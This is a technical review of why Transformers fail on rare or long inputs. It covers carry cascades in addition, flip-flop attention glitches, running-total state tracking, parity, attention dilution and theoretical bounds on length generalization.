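|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 35% | 3,514 |
| At least 2 | 3.6% | 357 |
| At least 3 | 0.31% | 31 |
| At least 4 | 0.027% | 2.7 |
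| All 9 | 0.000000045% | 0.0000045 |

Quirke and colleagues give a frequency of about 3 in 10,000 for the deepest class of cascades in ten-digit questions, which matches the row for at least four columns. A random test of 10,000 questions would contain about three of these, and roughly one such test in twenty would contain none. A model that got all of these questions wrong, and no others, would still score about 99.97%, so the failure would barely change the average, as with the credit notes among the invoices.

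A random test would need more than two billion questions, on average, to include one cascade through all nine columns, but a tester can write one directly, such as 5555555555 + 4444444448 = 10000000003.

### A rule that works from left to right

For the follow-up, Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small Transformers, nearly all with two or three layers, to add, subtract or do both on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. To put more cascades into the training data, they changed some digits in one of the two numbers in 60% of the questions so that those columns summed to 9. The other 40% of questions were random.

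By studying the accurate models, the researchers arrived at a method for adding from left to right without guessing. It gives each column one of three values, depending on whether the column will send a carry to its left:

- No, if the digits sum to 8 or less.
- Yes, if they sum to 10 or more.
- Uncertain, if they sum to 9.

The units column counts as "no" when it sums to 9, because nothing can carry into it. To combine the value X of one column with the value Y of the column to its right, the rule is:

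combine(X, Y) = Y if X is uncertain, and X otherwise

In 555 + 446, the hundreds and tens are both "uncertain", so combining them gives "uncertain". Combining that with the units, a "yes", gives "yes", so the first digit of the answer is 1. In 555 + 443, the units are a "no", so the first digit is 0 and the answer is 0998. Each later digit is the last digit of its column's sum after adding the carry from the right. The same rule determines that carry.

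The method suits a Transformer because it processes the columns in the order they appear in the text. When the researchers ran it as an ordinary program, it got all one million sums right.

Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than 10 errors per million questions on each operation they had learned. These 29 include 13 of the 16 models that only added. A two-layer model for five-digit sums made no errors. The accurate models also solved cascades as long as the ten-digit example above, which matters because a million random questions would include almost none of that length.

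The researchers also found the steps of the method inside all 27 accurate models that could add. In one five-digit model, keeping only the 48 of 152 components they had identified preserved 94% of its accuracy, while keeping 48 random components preserved none. The models differ from the written method in some details, and some don't determine a carry until they are about to write the digit that needs it.

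Subtraction also had rare cases. Early models answered −000000 instead of +000000 when the two numbers were identical, which happens in one in a million random six-digit questions. The researchers raised the share of such questions to 0.6%, but only two of the seven models trained purely on subtraction met the standard of fewer than 10 errors per million.

### Pretrained models check fewer columns

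Models trained only on sums might be a special case, so *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested three general-purpose language models: Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. The paper proposes that such models use only the next column to the right to predict a carry, and guess when that column doesn't determine whether there is one.

To test this, they wrote five sets of 100 three-digit sums. Mistral and Gemma produce one digit at a time, and this is how often they got the first digit right:

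| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from units, through tens that sum to 9 | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens sum to 9, but no carry arrives | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |

Both models were almost perfect when the tens column alone determined whether there was a carry, and clearly worse when it didn't. The sums in the last row involve no carry, so the hard part must be determining whether there is one. Each of these sums has only one column that adds up to 9, a case the tiny one-layer model could handle.

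Llama-3 writes up to three digits as a single token, and it got the first digit right in at least 99% of cases in every set. For six-digit answers, which take two tokens, its accuracy on the last digit of the first token fell sharply when a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016. Larger tokens seem to move the problem to longer numbers without solving it.

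The claim that the models guess is probably too strong. Baeumel and colleagues predicted 97.4% accuracy on the first digit of ordinary sums, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But they treated every column sum from 0 to 18 as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and comes up 10% of the time, so guessing whenever it occurs would give 95% accuracy. The models did better than that in three of four measurements, and they scored 71% to 86% on the two difficult sets, where guessing would give about 50%. They evidently use the units column sometimes, but not reliably.

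Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to predict. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and looking at the next column to the right fails to determine it for 30% of random digits, compared with 10% for two numbers. The share of fully correct answers fell from between 93% and 99% with two numbers to between 38% and 60% with four. A short lookahead can't explain all of this drop, since Gemma got the units digit right only 58% of the time with four numbers, even though that digit needs no carry.

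These models came out in 2023 and 2024, have 7 or 8 billion weights, and had to answer immediately. The results don't apply to a model that writes out a chain of thought, because it can add the digits from right to left before stating the answer.

### Writing the units digit first

If the direction of writing causes the difficulty, reversing it should help. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small Transformers to add two, three or four numbers below 1,000 and write the units digit first. They then tested the models on three kinds of sum that are uncommon in random data:

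| Kind of sum | Example | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard carry: the largest possible carry leaves every column | 999 + 999 = 1998 | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Close numbers: only the units digits differ | 314 + 316 + 311 + 319 = 1260 | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Edge result: the answer is within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 890 + 109 = 999 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

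Despite its name, the hard-carry test is a weak test of cascades. With two numbers, most of its columns sum to 10 or more and so produce a carry by themselves. The edge results test cascades better, because two numbers that add up to about 1,000 usually have several columns that sum to 9. Such pairs make up 0.5% of random questions, and they gave the lowest score for two numbers.

The declines are modest. The researchers selected models that scored above 97% on ordinary sums, so the scores of about 95% with four numbers must be declines, but 98.03% may not be one. These models write the digits to the right of a column before they reach it, so a lack of lookahead can't be the cause of the declines.

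The models also learned the highest digit first, even though they wrote it last. According to the researchers, this is because in random sums, a single input digit provides some information about the highest digit of the answer but none about the lower ones. When the researchers stopped training the model on the thousands digit, it failed to learn the other three, with error rates near 90%. So how a person would divide up the task is a poor guide to which parts will be hard for a model.

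### Too small a model or too few examples

Quirke and Barez had already added extra cascades to the original one-layer model's training data to speed up learning, so a lack of them does not explain its failure. In the follow-up, Quirke and colleagues found that adding even more made a one-layer model learn faster but did not lower its final error. Adding attention heads didn't help either, nor did adding a second layer with only two heads. The smallest model that worked had two layers with three heads each.

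One layer was therefore too few in these experiments, but the Transformer design itself was not the obstacle. It is harder to tell how much the enriched data contributed, since all the larger models trained on it. Experiments that change the data and keep the model the same provide better evidence.

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer to execute programs in MicroPy, a small programming language they designed. The model predicts one small step at a time, and software deletes finished work so the text stays short. The main version made no errors on 252 programs the researchers wrote. Some ran for thousands of steps, up to 7,552, although the training programs had at most 128.

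The researchers also tested the effect of leaving certain kinds of program out of the training data. In one case, every function in the training data took at least one argument (an input value). On a test program containing a function with no arguments, the model made 7 errors in 3,544 steps, all around calls to such functions. It got at least 99.8% of the steps right, but the program as a whole failed. The main version, which had trained on functions without arguments, made no errors at those calls.

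In the other case, the model had to copy out 52 entries in a single step, more than in any step it had trained on. Partway through, it wrote the wrong object's name, then completed the remaining 200 or so tokens correctly. The right name was in the prompt, and the output still looked well formed. The main version had trained on long steps like this and got the name right. These are only two examples, and the language's designers built both around weak points they had anticipated, but in each case the error disappeared once the training data covered the missing case.

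Sorting gives a similar result. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues trained a model to sort four numbers drawn at random from 0 to 9999. It sorted ordinary test questions perfectly but scored below 10% when the four numbers all had different lengths, as in 15, 4, 5303 and 920. Only about one random question in 57,000 has this mix of lengths. After the researchers changed the data so that three-digit and four-digit numbers were equally common, the model learned to handle those two lengths early in training.

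A small number of examples can be enough. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three. Including 50 much longer numbers among the 5,000 first factors in the training data enabled it to multiply 35-digit numbers too.

The experiments suggest that a Transformer with enough layers can represent the correct procedure, and that the training data largely determines whether it learns it. But adding the missing cases to the data requires someone to know what they are. For addition, people can work out the difficult cases from the rules of arithmetic, and a program can generate them in any quantity. The MicroPy researchers had designed the language and could list its constructions. No such list exists for the training data of a general language model, so its developers can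 only add examples of the rare cases they have thought of or already seen fail.

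## Remembering one bit: errors on unusually sparse and dense sequences

The carry in an addition is a one-bit memory. Most columns set it to 0 or 1, but columns whose digits sum to 9 leave it unchanged. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of memory by itself in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. Their Transformers made no errors on held-out data but made occasional errors on sequences that were rare in training. The researchers called these errors attention glitches. A much smaller network of an older design made none.

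### The flip-flop language

A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit, a 0 or a 1. Flip-flop language modelling turns its operation into text. There are three instructions, and a bit follows each of them:

- w (write) stores the bit that follows.
- i (ignore) changes nothing, and the bit that follows is a distraction.
- r (read) calls for the stored bit as the next symbol.

The sequence "w 1 i 0 i 0 r 1" is legal, because the bit after the read matches the most recent write. The sequence "w 1 i 0 w 0 r 1" is illegal, because the second write replaced the 1 with a 0.

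Every sequence starts with a write and ends with a read. A program draws the other instructions independently with fixed probabilities and chooses the bits after writes and ignores by coin flip. Liu and colleagues used sequences of 512 symbols, or 256 instructions with their bits. They trained on one set of probabilities and tested on three:

| Sequences | Write | Read | Ignore | Reads in the test set |
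|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and held-out | 10% | 10% | 80% | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 1% | 1% | 98% | 353,875 |
| Dense | 45% | 45% | 10% | 345,781 |

In the main experiments, only the bits after reads counted, since nobody can predict a coin flip.

The task is tiny, but many larger ones contain it. Keeping track of a variable in a program, for example, means returning the latest value and ignoring everything else. The task also matters mathematically because, by the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, flip-flops and a set of reversible components are enough to build any machine with a finite number of internal states.

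### How the tests magnify rare inputs

Sparse sequences are hard because the write may be far away from the read. For 100 instructions to pass without a write, every one of them has to be a read or an ignore. The probability of that is:

- in training, 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003
- in the sparse test, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The sparse test therefore makes such a gap about 14,000 times more likely. In dense sequences, the right bit is usually close, but the model can confuse it with many others. Dense sequences contain about 115 writes on average, compared with 26 in training.

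Sequences from all three distributions have the same length, and every instruction has some chance of appearing in each. Any legal test sequence could therefore have appeared in training with the same correct answers, but sequences that are rare in training are common in the tests.

The longest gaps without a write in the sparse test were possible in training but almost certainly never occurred there, so the models had to apply the rule at distances they had not been trained on. The baseline model trained on 160,000 sequences, which would contain about 4.2 million reads. On average, only about 70 of those reads would follow a gap of at least 100 instructions, and almost certainly none would follow a gap of 200. In the sparse test, about 26% of reads follow a gap of at least 100, and about 6% follow a gap of at least 200.

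The held-out test was very unlikely to reveal a problem with long gaps, because its 1,000 sequences together would contain, on average, only 0.4 reads after a gap of 100 or more.

### Transformers and an LSTM on the same task

Liu and colleagues trained Transformers of 64 sizes, from 46,000 to 101 million weights. They also trained 500 copies of a baseline model with six layers and 19 million weights, changing only the random seed. Apart from a few runs that had not finished learning, the models made no errors on the held-out data.

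The models' error rates on sparse and dense sequences varied widely from seed to seed, and only some runs avoided errors. Both the starting weights and the order of the training examples affected the error rates. The error rate on sparse sequences also rose and fell during training while the held-out score stayed flat, so a developer could not use the held-out score alone to decide when to stop training.

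The comparison model was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of recurrent network introduced in 1997. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a fixed-size list of numbers, its state, which it updates by the same rule at every step. This LSTM had one layer and 133,000 weights, and it trained on one-twentieth as much data as the Transformers. It made no errors on the rare sequences in any of its 100 runs.

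An LSTM has to carry the bit in its state, and a rule that keeps the bit through one ignore instruction also works for 200. A Transformer searches back through the text for the latest write at each read, because it has no such running state.

Since the LSTM learned the task from less data, the data did contain enough information to learn the rule. Nor is the task beyond a Transformer. Liu and colleagues proved that two layers with one attention head each are enough:

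1. The first layer marks every bit that follows a write.
2. The second layer gives each position j the score c × (mⱼ + j/T), where mⱼ is 1 for a marked position and 0 otherwise, T is the length of the sequence and c is a large constant.

Every marked position scores higher than every unmarked one, and the latest marked position scores highest. If c is large enough, nearly all the attention goes to the right bit. The difficulty must come from what the models learn in ordinary training.

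### Possible causes of the errors

The Transformers were right on most reads in the sparse test, whereas a model that used only the last few dozen symbols would have to guess after a long gap. They also made errors on dense sequences, where the write is usually nearby. Both results are evidence against the simplest explanation for the errors, a short memory.

Another possibility is that attention is too spread out. Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so the wrong positions always have some influence, and their combined influence can grow with their number. This could explain some errors on dense sequences, which have four times as many writes as the training sequences.

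Concentrating all the attention on one position would not be enough either, because the model could choose the wrong one. Liu and colleagues showed this for a one-layer model that encodes each position as a number proportional to its place in the sequence. The attention score between positions i and j then includes a term of the form k × i × j. As sequences get longer, a positive k eventually gives late positions the most attention even when they contain no write, while a negative k eventually gives an early write more attention than a later one. The model can work at every length only if k is exactly zero, and training on sequences of limited length does little to push k to that value.

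They saw something similar in a one-layer model trained on sequences of 500 inputs. They tested it on a sequence of 834 inputs that contained only two writes. Early in the sequence, the model attended to the latest write. By the end, its attention had drifted to recent positions that contained no information about the bit.

These explain how a Transformer can fail at the task, but Liu and colleagues did not establish which caused which errors in the larger models, and several may operate at once.

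### What reduced the errors

In total, Liu and colleagues evaluated 10,625 Transformers, with at least 25 seeds for each change they tried. These were the main results:

- **Rare sequences in the training data.** An equal mix of sparse, dense and more ordinary sequences worked best by a wide margin. In 6 of 25 runs, the model made no errors at all.
- **More of the same data.** Three or ten times as much ordinary data, or as many training steps, reduced errors on sparse sequences but increased them on dense ones.
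- **Model size.** Neither larger nor smaller models were consistently better.
- **Dropout.** This method sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero during training. Applying it to half of the numbers in the token vectors cut errors on sparse sequences by a factor of about 100.
- **Position encodings.** Fixed encodings, which don't change during training, helped on dense sequences but had no clear benefit on sparse ones.
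- **Attention sharpening.** An extra penalty during training discouraged spread-out attention, and reduced errors by a factor of about ten.

One version of the sharpening penalty is the entropy of the attention weights αⱼ:

H = −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ

H is zero when all the weight is on a single position and largest when the weight is equal everywhere. The penalty made attention sharper, but some models then concentrated their attention on the wrong write, often an early one. Only training on the rare sequences themselves reliably removed the errors on both sparse and dense sequences; no combination of the other methods did.

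Even that left at least one error in 19 of 25 runs. Still, changing only the training data greatly improved the Transformer's results, and replacing the Transformer with an LSTM had succeeded without any change to the data. The weakness therefore depends on both the network and the data. A Transformer must be trained on the rare cases to learn a rule that an LSTM learns from common ones.

### Why anything below 100% counts as failure

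Most benchmarks would treat an accuracy of 99.99% as success. Liu and colleagues count any error as a failure, mainly because they see the flip-flop as a component of longer computations. Suppose a computation reads from memory 1,000 times, each read has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and a single wrong read spoils the result. It will then fail with probability:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The task also has no ambiguous cases that could excuse an error, and the LSTM shows that a perfect test score is achievable.

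This is a sensible standard for a component, but it doesn't measure how badly a model fails. A model with one error in 350,000 reads and a model that guesses every time both fall short of 100%. A perfect score on a finite test also doesn't prove that a model will never make an error. The error rates are also needed, and in practice Liu and colleagues used them to compare their models.

### Newer ways of encoding position

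Later work has mostly tried to fix the problem by changing how attention uses position. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, argue that standard attention has trouble combining relevance (is this a write?) with recency (is it the latest one?). Their method, Threshold Relative Attention, first removes every position whose relevance score is not above zero, then measures distance by counting only the positions that remain, so the latest write can still be at distance one after 200 ignores.

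They compared it with eight other versions of a four-layer Transformer, using four seeds each. All nine scored 100% on held-out data. Here is how seven of them did on rare sequences:

| Version | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 99.97% | 0.15% |
| Learned encoding of absolute position | 90.6% | 27.4% |
| Learned encoding of relative position | 70.5% | 41.2% |
| Rotary encoding (RoPE) | 72.8% | 100% |
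| Forgetting Transformer | 93.4% | 100% |
| Contextual Position Encoding (CoPE) | 95.1% | 100% |
| Threshold Relative Attention | 100% | 100% |

Rotary encoding, which most current language models use, rotates each query and key vector by an angle that depends on its position. The Forgetting Transformer learns to reduce the weight of older text, and CoPE uses the content of the text to determine which tokens count towards a position.

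The figures are percentages of sequences in which every read is correct. The two columns are not directly comparable because a dense sequence contains about 115 reads and a sparse one only three or four. If errors are independent and equally likely at every read, a score of 0.15% on dense sequences corresponds to an error rate of about 6% per read. Rotary encoding's score of 72.8% on sparse sequences corresponds to about 9%, which is worse.

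Opper and colleagues say their model is, as far as they know, the first Transformer to solve the benchmark completely. All four seeds were perfect, but four is few for a task on which results vary so much between seeds. They also devised a harder test, in which the model has to find the symbol just before or just after the first or last occurrence of a trigger, in sequences up to ten times longer than in training. Their method scored between 95.6% and 100% on the four versions of this test. The Forgetting Transformer, which had come close on the original benchmark, scored between 52% and 76%.

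Other studies disagree about which encodings work. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, almost perfectly solves both the sparse and dense versions. Liu and colleagues had also tried ALiBi, but it did not eliminate the errors. The same 2025 study found that rotary encoding did better on sparse sequences than on dense ones, the reverse of the result in the table. *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024) reports that Transformers with absolute position encodings failed to learn the task at all, although Opper and colleagues' Transformers, which also used absolute encodings, scored 100% on held-out data. The studies used different models and training set-ups, so a result for one encoding may not hold for another model.

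### When every earlier input matters

In a flip-flop sequence, the latest write makes everything before it irrelevant, so one successful lookup is enough. Other kinds of state tracking (keeping a changing situation up to date) depend on the entire history. In a running total, for example, changing any earlier number changes the answer.

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) studied running totals in more than 200,000 training runs. The model receives a list of numbers and has to add them modulo m, keeping only the remainder after dividing by m. For the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and m = 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. For their main measurements, they looked for the smallest training set from which a model could learn to handle new lists of the same kind, and did not use rare or extreme inputs. A size counted as sufficient if at least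 one of 15 runs succeeded.

These are the results for m = 5 and lists of 2 to 20 numbers:

| What the model has to produce | Examples for a Transformer | Examples for an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final total | Not learned | Not learned |
| All running totals, after reading the whole list | 1,700 | 68,100 |
| Each running total as soon as it reads the number | 2 million | 80 |

The second row is a chain of thought. It suits the Transformer, which can attend to both the list and the totals already written, whereas an LSTM has to hold the whole list in its fixed-size state before it starts writing. The third row suits the LSTM, which only needs to update one total at each step. Even with each network in its better format, the Transformer needed about 20 times as many examples as the LSTM.

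The simplest task was to decide whether a list of up to 20 zeros and ones has an odd sum. The LSTM learned this from 64 examples, given only the final answer for each. The Transformer did not learn it even from the largest training set.

To explain the difference, Ebrahimi and colleagues measured whether learning one length helps with another. They compared the examples needed for separate models, one per length, with the examples needed for a single model that handles all lengths:

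κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

Here Nₙ is the size of the smallest sufficient training set for lists of n numbers, and N_joint is the size of the smallest one for all lengths together. If κ is well above 1, the model reuses what it learns across lengths. κ was well above 1 for LSTMs, except when they had to write a chain of thought. For Transformers κ was about 1 or lower. With a chain of thought it was 0.28, so one Transformer for all lengths needed more than three times as many examples as all the separate models combined. This suggests that the Transformers learned a different solution for each length instead of one repeatable step. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the tendency to learn a repeatable step an induction bias.

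The models' performance on longer lists fits this explanation. On lists twice as long as any in training, the Transformers barely beat chance in any format. LSTMs that gave a total after each number were nearly always right, with exceptions mainly when m was large. But LSTMs that wrote a chain of thought also failed on longer lists, so recurrence did not guarantee success.

These experiments strengthen the case that the Transformer design contributes to the problem, since the networks performed so differently even when the test matched the training data. They don't show how much the design matters in models trained on trillions of tokens, because the Transformers tested had at most six layers and were trained from scratch on artificial tasks.

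Recurrence also has a drawback. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 network designs on 16 small tasks. LSTMs and a similar recurrent network did far better than the others at keeping running totals and tracking rearranged items. Transformers and the newer linear recurrent networks, whose simpler update rule allows faster training, scored near zero on both. But the LSTMs struggled to copy text or look up facts given earlier in a sequence, which Transformers did well.

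One of the Transformers that scored near zero used PaTH, a position encoding that depends on the tokens between two positions, not just their distance. *PaTH Attention* (2025) had reported success on state-tracking tasks where rotary encoding failed. Zuhri and colleagues used models with fewer than 220,000 weights, so size or training may explain the difference.

*Tasklets* also includes a flip-flop task, but its test sequences have the same format as the training data. It therefore can't detect the errors that Liu and colleagues found, all of which appeared on rare sequences.

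### Do glitches explain hallucinations?

Liu and colleagues suspect that attention glitches cause some closed-domain hallucinations in large language models, in which a model contradicts the text it was given. For example, if one email sets a meeting for Tuesday and a later one moves it to Thursday, a model that reads both and answers "Tuesday" has in effect returned an overwritten bit.

To see whether such errors occur in natural language, they translated flip-flop sequences into stories. Alice turns a light on or off, which corresponds to writing a bit, while Bob eats an apple or a banana, which the model should ignore. After one short example, the model had to say whether the light was on. They tested three sizes of GPT-2 and two larger models, Pythia 12B and GPT-NeoX 20B, on 500 stories of each length. The larger models did best, but every model became less accurate as the stories got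 longer.

Liu and colleagues also explained the original rules to GPT-4 in ChatGPT. It gave correct answers on sequences of up to 400 symbols but made errors on longer ones, including one of 1,000. GPT-4 also made mistakes in 16-digit additions, which is consistent with a faulty one-bit memory for the carry. But the researchers chose these additions because they produced errors, so the examples don't show how common such errors were.

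All these models date from 2023 or earlier. The results show that they could lose track of a simple fact, but they don't show why. A model might have misunderstood the task after seeing only one example, or done poorly on long repetitive stories for some other reason. A chain of thought could help, because a model that regularly writes down the current state never has to look far back for it. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and they note that a glitch could still occur within a single reasoning step.

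Errors in the training data can cause hallucinations too, and so can facts from training that override the text in front of the model. Large models also train on far more varied text than the flip-flop models did, and varied training data was the most effective remedy for glitches.

If glitches mattered much for ordinary text, designs that avoid them might predict it better. Opper and colleagues trained their nine versions on Wikipedia articles, with about 100 million weights each. At the length used in training, Threshold Relative Attention was barely better than rotary encoding, with a perplexity of 30.04 against 30.11 (lower is better). The best version, the Differential Transformer, reached 29.46, although it had solved only 77.8% of sparse flip-flop sequences. Threshold Relative Attention clearly beat rotary encoding on much longer passages. But rare errors can have little effect on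 perplexity, and none of these experiments measured hallucinations.

The hypothesis is plausible but unproven, and it is hard to refute because it only concerns "some" hallucinations. Stronger evidence would come from finding the attention heads that perform a lookup in a large model, showing that they attend to the wrong passage when the model hallucinates, and correcting the answer by redirecting them. That may be difficult even in small models. Liu and colleagues found networks that answered correctly while giving more attention to a wrong position than to the right one, so a misdirected head does not by itself show that a glitch caused the error.

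## What theory says about long and unusual inputs

When a Transformer fails on long inputs, there are three possible explanations, each with a different remedy:

- No choice of weights solves the task at every length, so only a different design would help.
- Suitable weights exist but training doesn't find them, so a different training method or different data might help.
- Training finds weights that work at the lengths in the training data but not beyond them, so longer examples might help.

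A Transformer can fail at a task because its architecture can't solve it or because it didn't learn the solution in training, and people often confuse the two. For example, a two-layer Transformer can solve the flip-flop task, so the errors on it come from training. Most of the theory concerns similarly simple tasks, in which a model decides whether a string of symbols follows an exact rule.

### Parity and the limits of a fixed-size Transformer

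Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit reverses the answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained Transformers on this task using only the final answers, and the models failed to learn it.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved a strict limit for hard attention, a simplification in which each head uses only the highest-scoring position. For any such Transformer, one can fix a small share of the bits so that nearly all of the attention goes to them. The output then depends on only a limited number of the other bits, however long the string is. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the correct answer but not the model's, so the model must get some long strings wrong.

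Hahn proved a weaker result for softmax attention, which real Transformers use. If the attention scores stay within a fixed limit, the largest possible weight on any one position shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the string. Flipping one bit therefore changes the final output by an amount of order 1/n. Two strings that differ in one bit need opposite answers, but the model's outputs for them become almost identical as n grows, and its confidence falls towards chance. Its answers could still all be correct, since a probability of 0.501 is enough to favour the right one. Hahn noted that proving a limit on accuracy as strong as the one for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

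The softmax result assumes that the number of layers, the number of heads and the size of the weights stay fixed as strings get longer. It also assumes that the model's other operations are smooth and that the model answers without writing intermediate steps. For any maximum length, some Transformer solves parity perfectly up to that length.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, went further and built a two-layer Transformer that solves parity at every length:

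1. The first layer attends equally to all positions, which gives the share of 1s, k/n.
2. A small network uses this share to mark position number k.
3. The second layer checks whether the marked position is odd or even, using a position encoding that alternates between +1 and −1.

The correct answer always gets the higher probability, but only by a small margin. For even n, the final score favours it by 2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant. With n = 1,000, its probability is at most 0.5000005. Always choosing the likelier answer would therefore give perfect accuracy, but sampling would be correct only about half the time. In 16-bit arithmetic, this probability rounds to exactly 0.5.

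Chiang and Cholak's position encoding depends on the length of the string, but *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a three-layer construction that avoids this. Transformers can therefore compute parity in principle. Yet when Chiang and Cholak trained Transformers with the same numbers of layers and heads as in their own construction, none learned parity under any settings they tried. A possible reason is that when they varied one weight in their construction, the error rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent, which improves weights by following the local slope, would have trouble finding the right value.

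### How attention spreads over a long text

A short calculation shows why long texts weaken attention. Suppose the right token scores g points higher than each of the other T − 1 tokens, which all have the same score s. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the right token's weight is:

e^(s+g) / (e^(s+g) + (T − 1)e^s) = e^g / (e^g + T − 1)

For g = 5, e^g is about 148, which gives:

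| Tokens in the text | Weight on the right token | Weight on all the others together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 512 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

To keep half the weight on the right token, g must equal ln(T − 1), which is 4.6 for 100 tokens, 6.9 for 1,000 and 13.8 for a million. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that with a finite vocabulary, the weights in any attention head that covers the whole text must eventually spread out as the text gets longer.

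A low weight doesn't always cause a wrong answer. Chiang and Cholak analysed a simple one-layer model that decides whether a string starts with a 1. The first symbol gets extra weight, but each later 1 also pushes the model towards "yes" and each later 0 towards "no". With g = 5 and 1,000 tokens, the first symbol counts as much as 148 later ones. In a random string the later symbols nearly cancel out, and by their formula the model would fail on only about one string in a million. But it would fail on every string that starts with a 1 and in which fewer than about 43% of the symbols are 1s. As with long carry cascades, a random test would almost certainly miss these strings.

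The same formula suggests how a model can work only at its training lengths. An advantage of ln 9, or about 2.2, is just enough to classify every string of ten tokens correctly. At 1,000 tokens, a model with that advantage would get only about 60% of random strings right. Chiang and Cholak saw this pattern in Transformers trained on strings of length 10, which did barely better than guessing at length 1,000.

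They remedied this by multiplying the attention scores by log n. This turns e^g into n^g, so even with g = 1 the right token keeps about half the weight at any length. With this change, the models solved the task perfectly at length 1,000, whatever length they had trained on. In a translation experiment with training sentences of up to 20 tokens and longer test sentences, scaling raised the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths.

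In real text, the other tokens don't all have the same score. Hayase and Karakida (2026) proved in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the right amount of scaling depends on how many tokens score close to the highest score. This suggests that hiding a fact among near-duplicates is a harder test than hiding it in the same amount of unrelated text.

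Several 2026 studies found this spreading of attention in practice. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that in one model with full attention, the average entropy of the attention weights rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. These values correspond to equal attention over about 85 and 1,180 tokens. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies spreading as the cause of failures to find the right documents in about a million tokens of text.

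Sharper attention helps with long inputs but can't correct errors in the scores. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a fixed sharpness tuned for tables of 8 cards failed from 48 cards onwards, while one that increased with the logarithm of the number of competitors worked at every size tried, up to 364 cards. But even with all the weight on the highest-scoring item, trained networks chose correctly in only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items, because small errors in the scores put the wrong item on top in the rest.

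### Tasks with short programs

Researchers have looked for a general way to predict which tasks a Transformer will handle at new lengths. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions mirror the operations of a Transformer. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that Transformers generalize in length on a task if and only if it has a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of the language. Intuitively, a short program uses the same few instructions at every length, so a model that learns it from short examples can also apply it to long ones. Without the restrictions, the conjecture would wrongly predict that Transformers generalize in length on parity, which is easy to write in the original RASP.

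Copying text shows how much a small change can matter. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) cites experiments in which Transformers could copy strings longer than those they had trained on if no token occurred twice, but failed if tokens repeated.

Huang and colleagues later made the conjecture more precise with C-RASP, a version of the language in which programs count symbols and compare the counts. Checking whether a string has more a's than b's takes one comparison. To check brackets nested up to four deep, a program tests that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 throughout the string and is 0 at the end.

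Huang and colleagues assumed an idealized learner rather than ordinary training. They proved that, once its training examples are long enough, this learner generalizes to every length on tasks that can be expressed in C-RASP, a language for simple counting programs. This suggests that tasks with no such program deserve early tests beyond the training lengths.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) write in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that experimental results have been predicted well by whether C-RASP can express the task, and that larger models and more data often don't help. They cite a study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights, all trained on 15-digit addition, failed at 20 digits.

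### How long the training examples must be

Huang and colleagues proved that some training length is enough, but didn't show how long it must be. Izzo and colleagues gave the first numerical bounds on this length for Transformers. They compared two idealized models, one of which can be thought of as the correct solution and the other as the result of training. If the two agree to within ε on every input up to length N, they also agree to within a constant multiple of ε on every longer input.

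The proof pairs each long input with a short one that has nearly the same proportions of tokens in the places that receive attention. Each model therefore gives nearly the same output for both. Since the two models' outputs match on the short input, they must nearly match on the long one.

For one layer, the required N is at most of the order of the larger of these two quantities:

2^(p/γ)  and  L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ² / ε²

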